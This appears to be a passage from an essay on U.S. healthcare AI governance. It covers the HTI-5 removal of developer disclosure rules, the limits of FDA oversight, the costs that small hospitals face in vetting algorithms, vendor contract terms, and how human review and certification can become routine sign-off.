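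Federal rules on what developers must disclose are about to get weaker. The HTI-1 rule required developers of certified health record software to give users plain-language information about the predictive tools they supply. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), this included the intended use, uses outside the tool's scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. This information would have answered several of Ploug and Holm's questions. It would also have shown whether the system was meant for a patient like this one, a question missing from their list.

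A new rule, HTI-5, removes all these disclosure requirements on 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The health department's technology office (ONC) had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It still cut the AI disclosure requirements. The rule also removes annual review requirements, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

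ONC's proposal to remove the disclosures cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members the disclosures were supposed to benefit, asked ONC to keep them. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to nutrition labels. The people most likely to need such a label are the committee choosing a tool and the researcher investigating it. Usefulness at the bedside is a poor measure of the label's value to them, though ONC may be right that few clinicians consult it while treating a patient.

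Developers still have some duties after the federal certification rule was narrowed. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises them to check their contracts, anti-discrimination law and any FDA requirements that apply. Starting in January, California's SB 503 will also require developers to document training data and tests.

The FDA regulates only part of this software. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from an advocacy group unconnected with Epic Systems, sets out the main exemption. Software that gives recommendations to a professional generally falls outside device regulation if the professional can independently review the basis for them and is not meant to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images, such as CAD, does not qualify. The exemption depends on the developer's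 intended use, but once the software is embedded, staff may come to rely primarily on a score that the developer meant as one consideration among several.

For products that count as devices, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the software, which is unlikely when a model fails to flag a patient. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor AI devices after sale. That September, it asked for public comment on how to measure the devices' performance in real use, and said the request did not set out regulatory expectations. Neither document requires a hospital to test the devices it already has.

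### Who can afford to keep checking

Checking an algorithm properly is expensive. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says people at major hospital systems have told him that vetting a complex new algorithm and its introduction can cost $300,000 to $500,000 (Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*). At that price, a hospital would spend $6 million to $10 million on 20 such tools, not counting later monitoring. Cohen worries that patients of small hospitals will lose access to useful AI because their hospitals cannot afford the safeguards.

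Joint Commission leaders say their certification should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The guidance helps by letting hospitals use their existing safety committees and scale monitoring to risk. But CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists obstacles that a flexible standard doesn't remove, including limited data systems, small compliance teams and high staff turnover.

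Small hospitals also have too few cases to use the trigger in the example, a problem that money would not solve. At a hospital with 10 sepsis cases a month, an alert that still caught 60% of cases on average would catch fewer than half in about one month in six by chance alone. The hospital would need ten months to collect the 100 cases that the larger hospital has in one.

Hospitals could share the work of evaluation, and Cohen calls it a waste for them to repeat the same evaluations without sharing what they learn. The Biden administration wanted private "assurance labs" to test algorithms to agreed standards, but Cohen says the Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes the approach. A shared laboratory could check the training data, look for known faults and write the code for measuring outcomes. It could not choose the threshold for each hospital, as the gap between Michigan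 and Emory shows. Small hospitals with similar patients could pool their results to choose a threshold.

A hospital's contract with the vendor can make all of this easier or impossible. The hospital needs the right to test the system and share the results, export its logs, get advance notice of updates, and switch it off without a penalty. After HTI-5, it will also have to negotiate for information that developers previously had to provide. Some commenters on the rule warned that vendors might sell removed features back to hospitals as premium extras. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices.

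Large buyers can insist on terms. Hackensack Meridian Health, which has 18 hospitals in New Jersey, bars vendors from using its patients' data for their own benefit unless the vendors can show how sharing it would improve those patients' care, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. A health centre with one site has little chance of winning such a clause on its own, so the loss of a federal minimum probably matters most to small buyers.

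### When review becomes a routine

Hospitals often reassure people that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks or approves an output before it takes effect. Research from 2026 gives reasons to doubt this reassurance. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, a person read every mammogram, yet when the AI missed a cancer, the readers did much worse than they did without the AI. Pozzi and colleagues also object that rules on human oversight give the person little guidance on when to overrule the system. A person who sees only what the software displays, or who has no authority to change the result, can do little more than sign off on it.

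A review committee can also come to take the system for granted. Its members may see normal figures on the vendor's dashboard and renew the approval. Ward staff then hear that the hospital has reviewed the system and have one more reason not to question it. The approval becomes a black box in the sociological sense, because people accept the decision without looking at how the committee reached it.

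Certification could encourage this. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification* describes how the consultancy BENZAIT prepared Hackensack Meridian, the first health system to be certified. BENZAIT helps run Hackensack Meridian's AI governance programme and also assembled the evidence for each standard. Certification took three weeks, though the framework behind it had been in use for four years. The preparation led to new procedures for informing patients, monitoring AI tools and reporting safety problems. But it is much easier for an assessor to confirm that a procedure exists than to determine whether a committee would use it to withdraw a popular tool.

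A hospital could count how often its reviews lead to a change. If a committee has renewed 40 approvals without ever altering a threshold, restricting a tool or removing one, it may have stopped reviewing the tools critically. But the tools may also have been good enough to keep unchanged, so the count is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

A hospital could test whether its committee would notice a misleading evaluation. The first version of Epic's sepsis model looked excellent at Michigan, with an AUROC of 0.87, until researchers excluded the scores from after clinicians had acted. The hospital could give its committee an anonymous report with only that AUROC in it and see whether anyone asks when the scores were taken.
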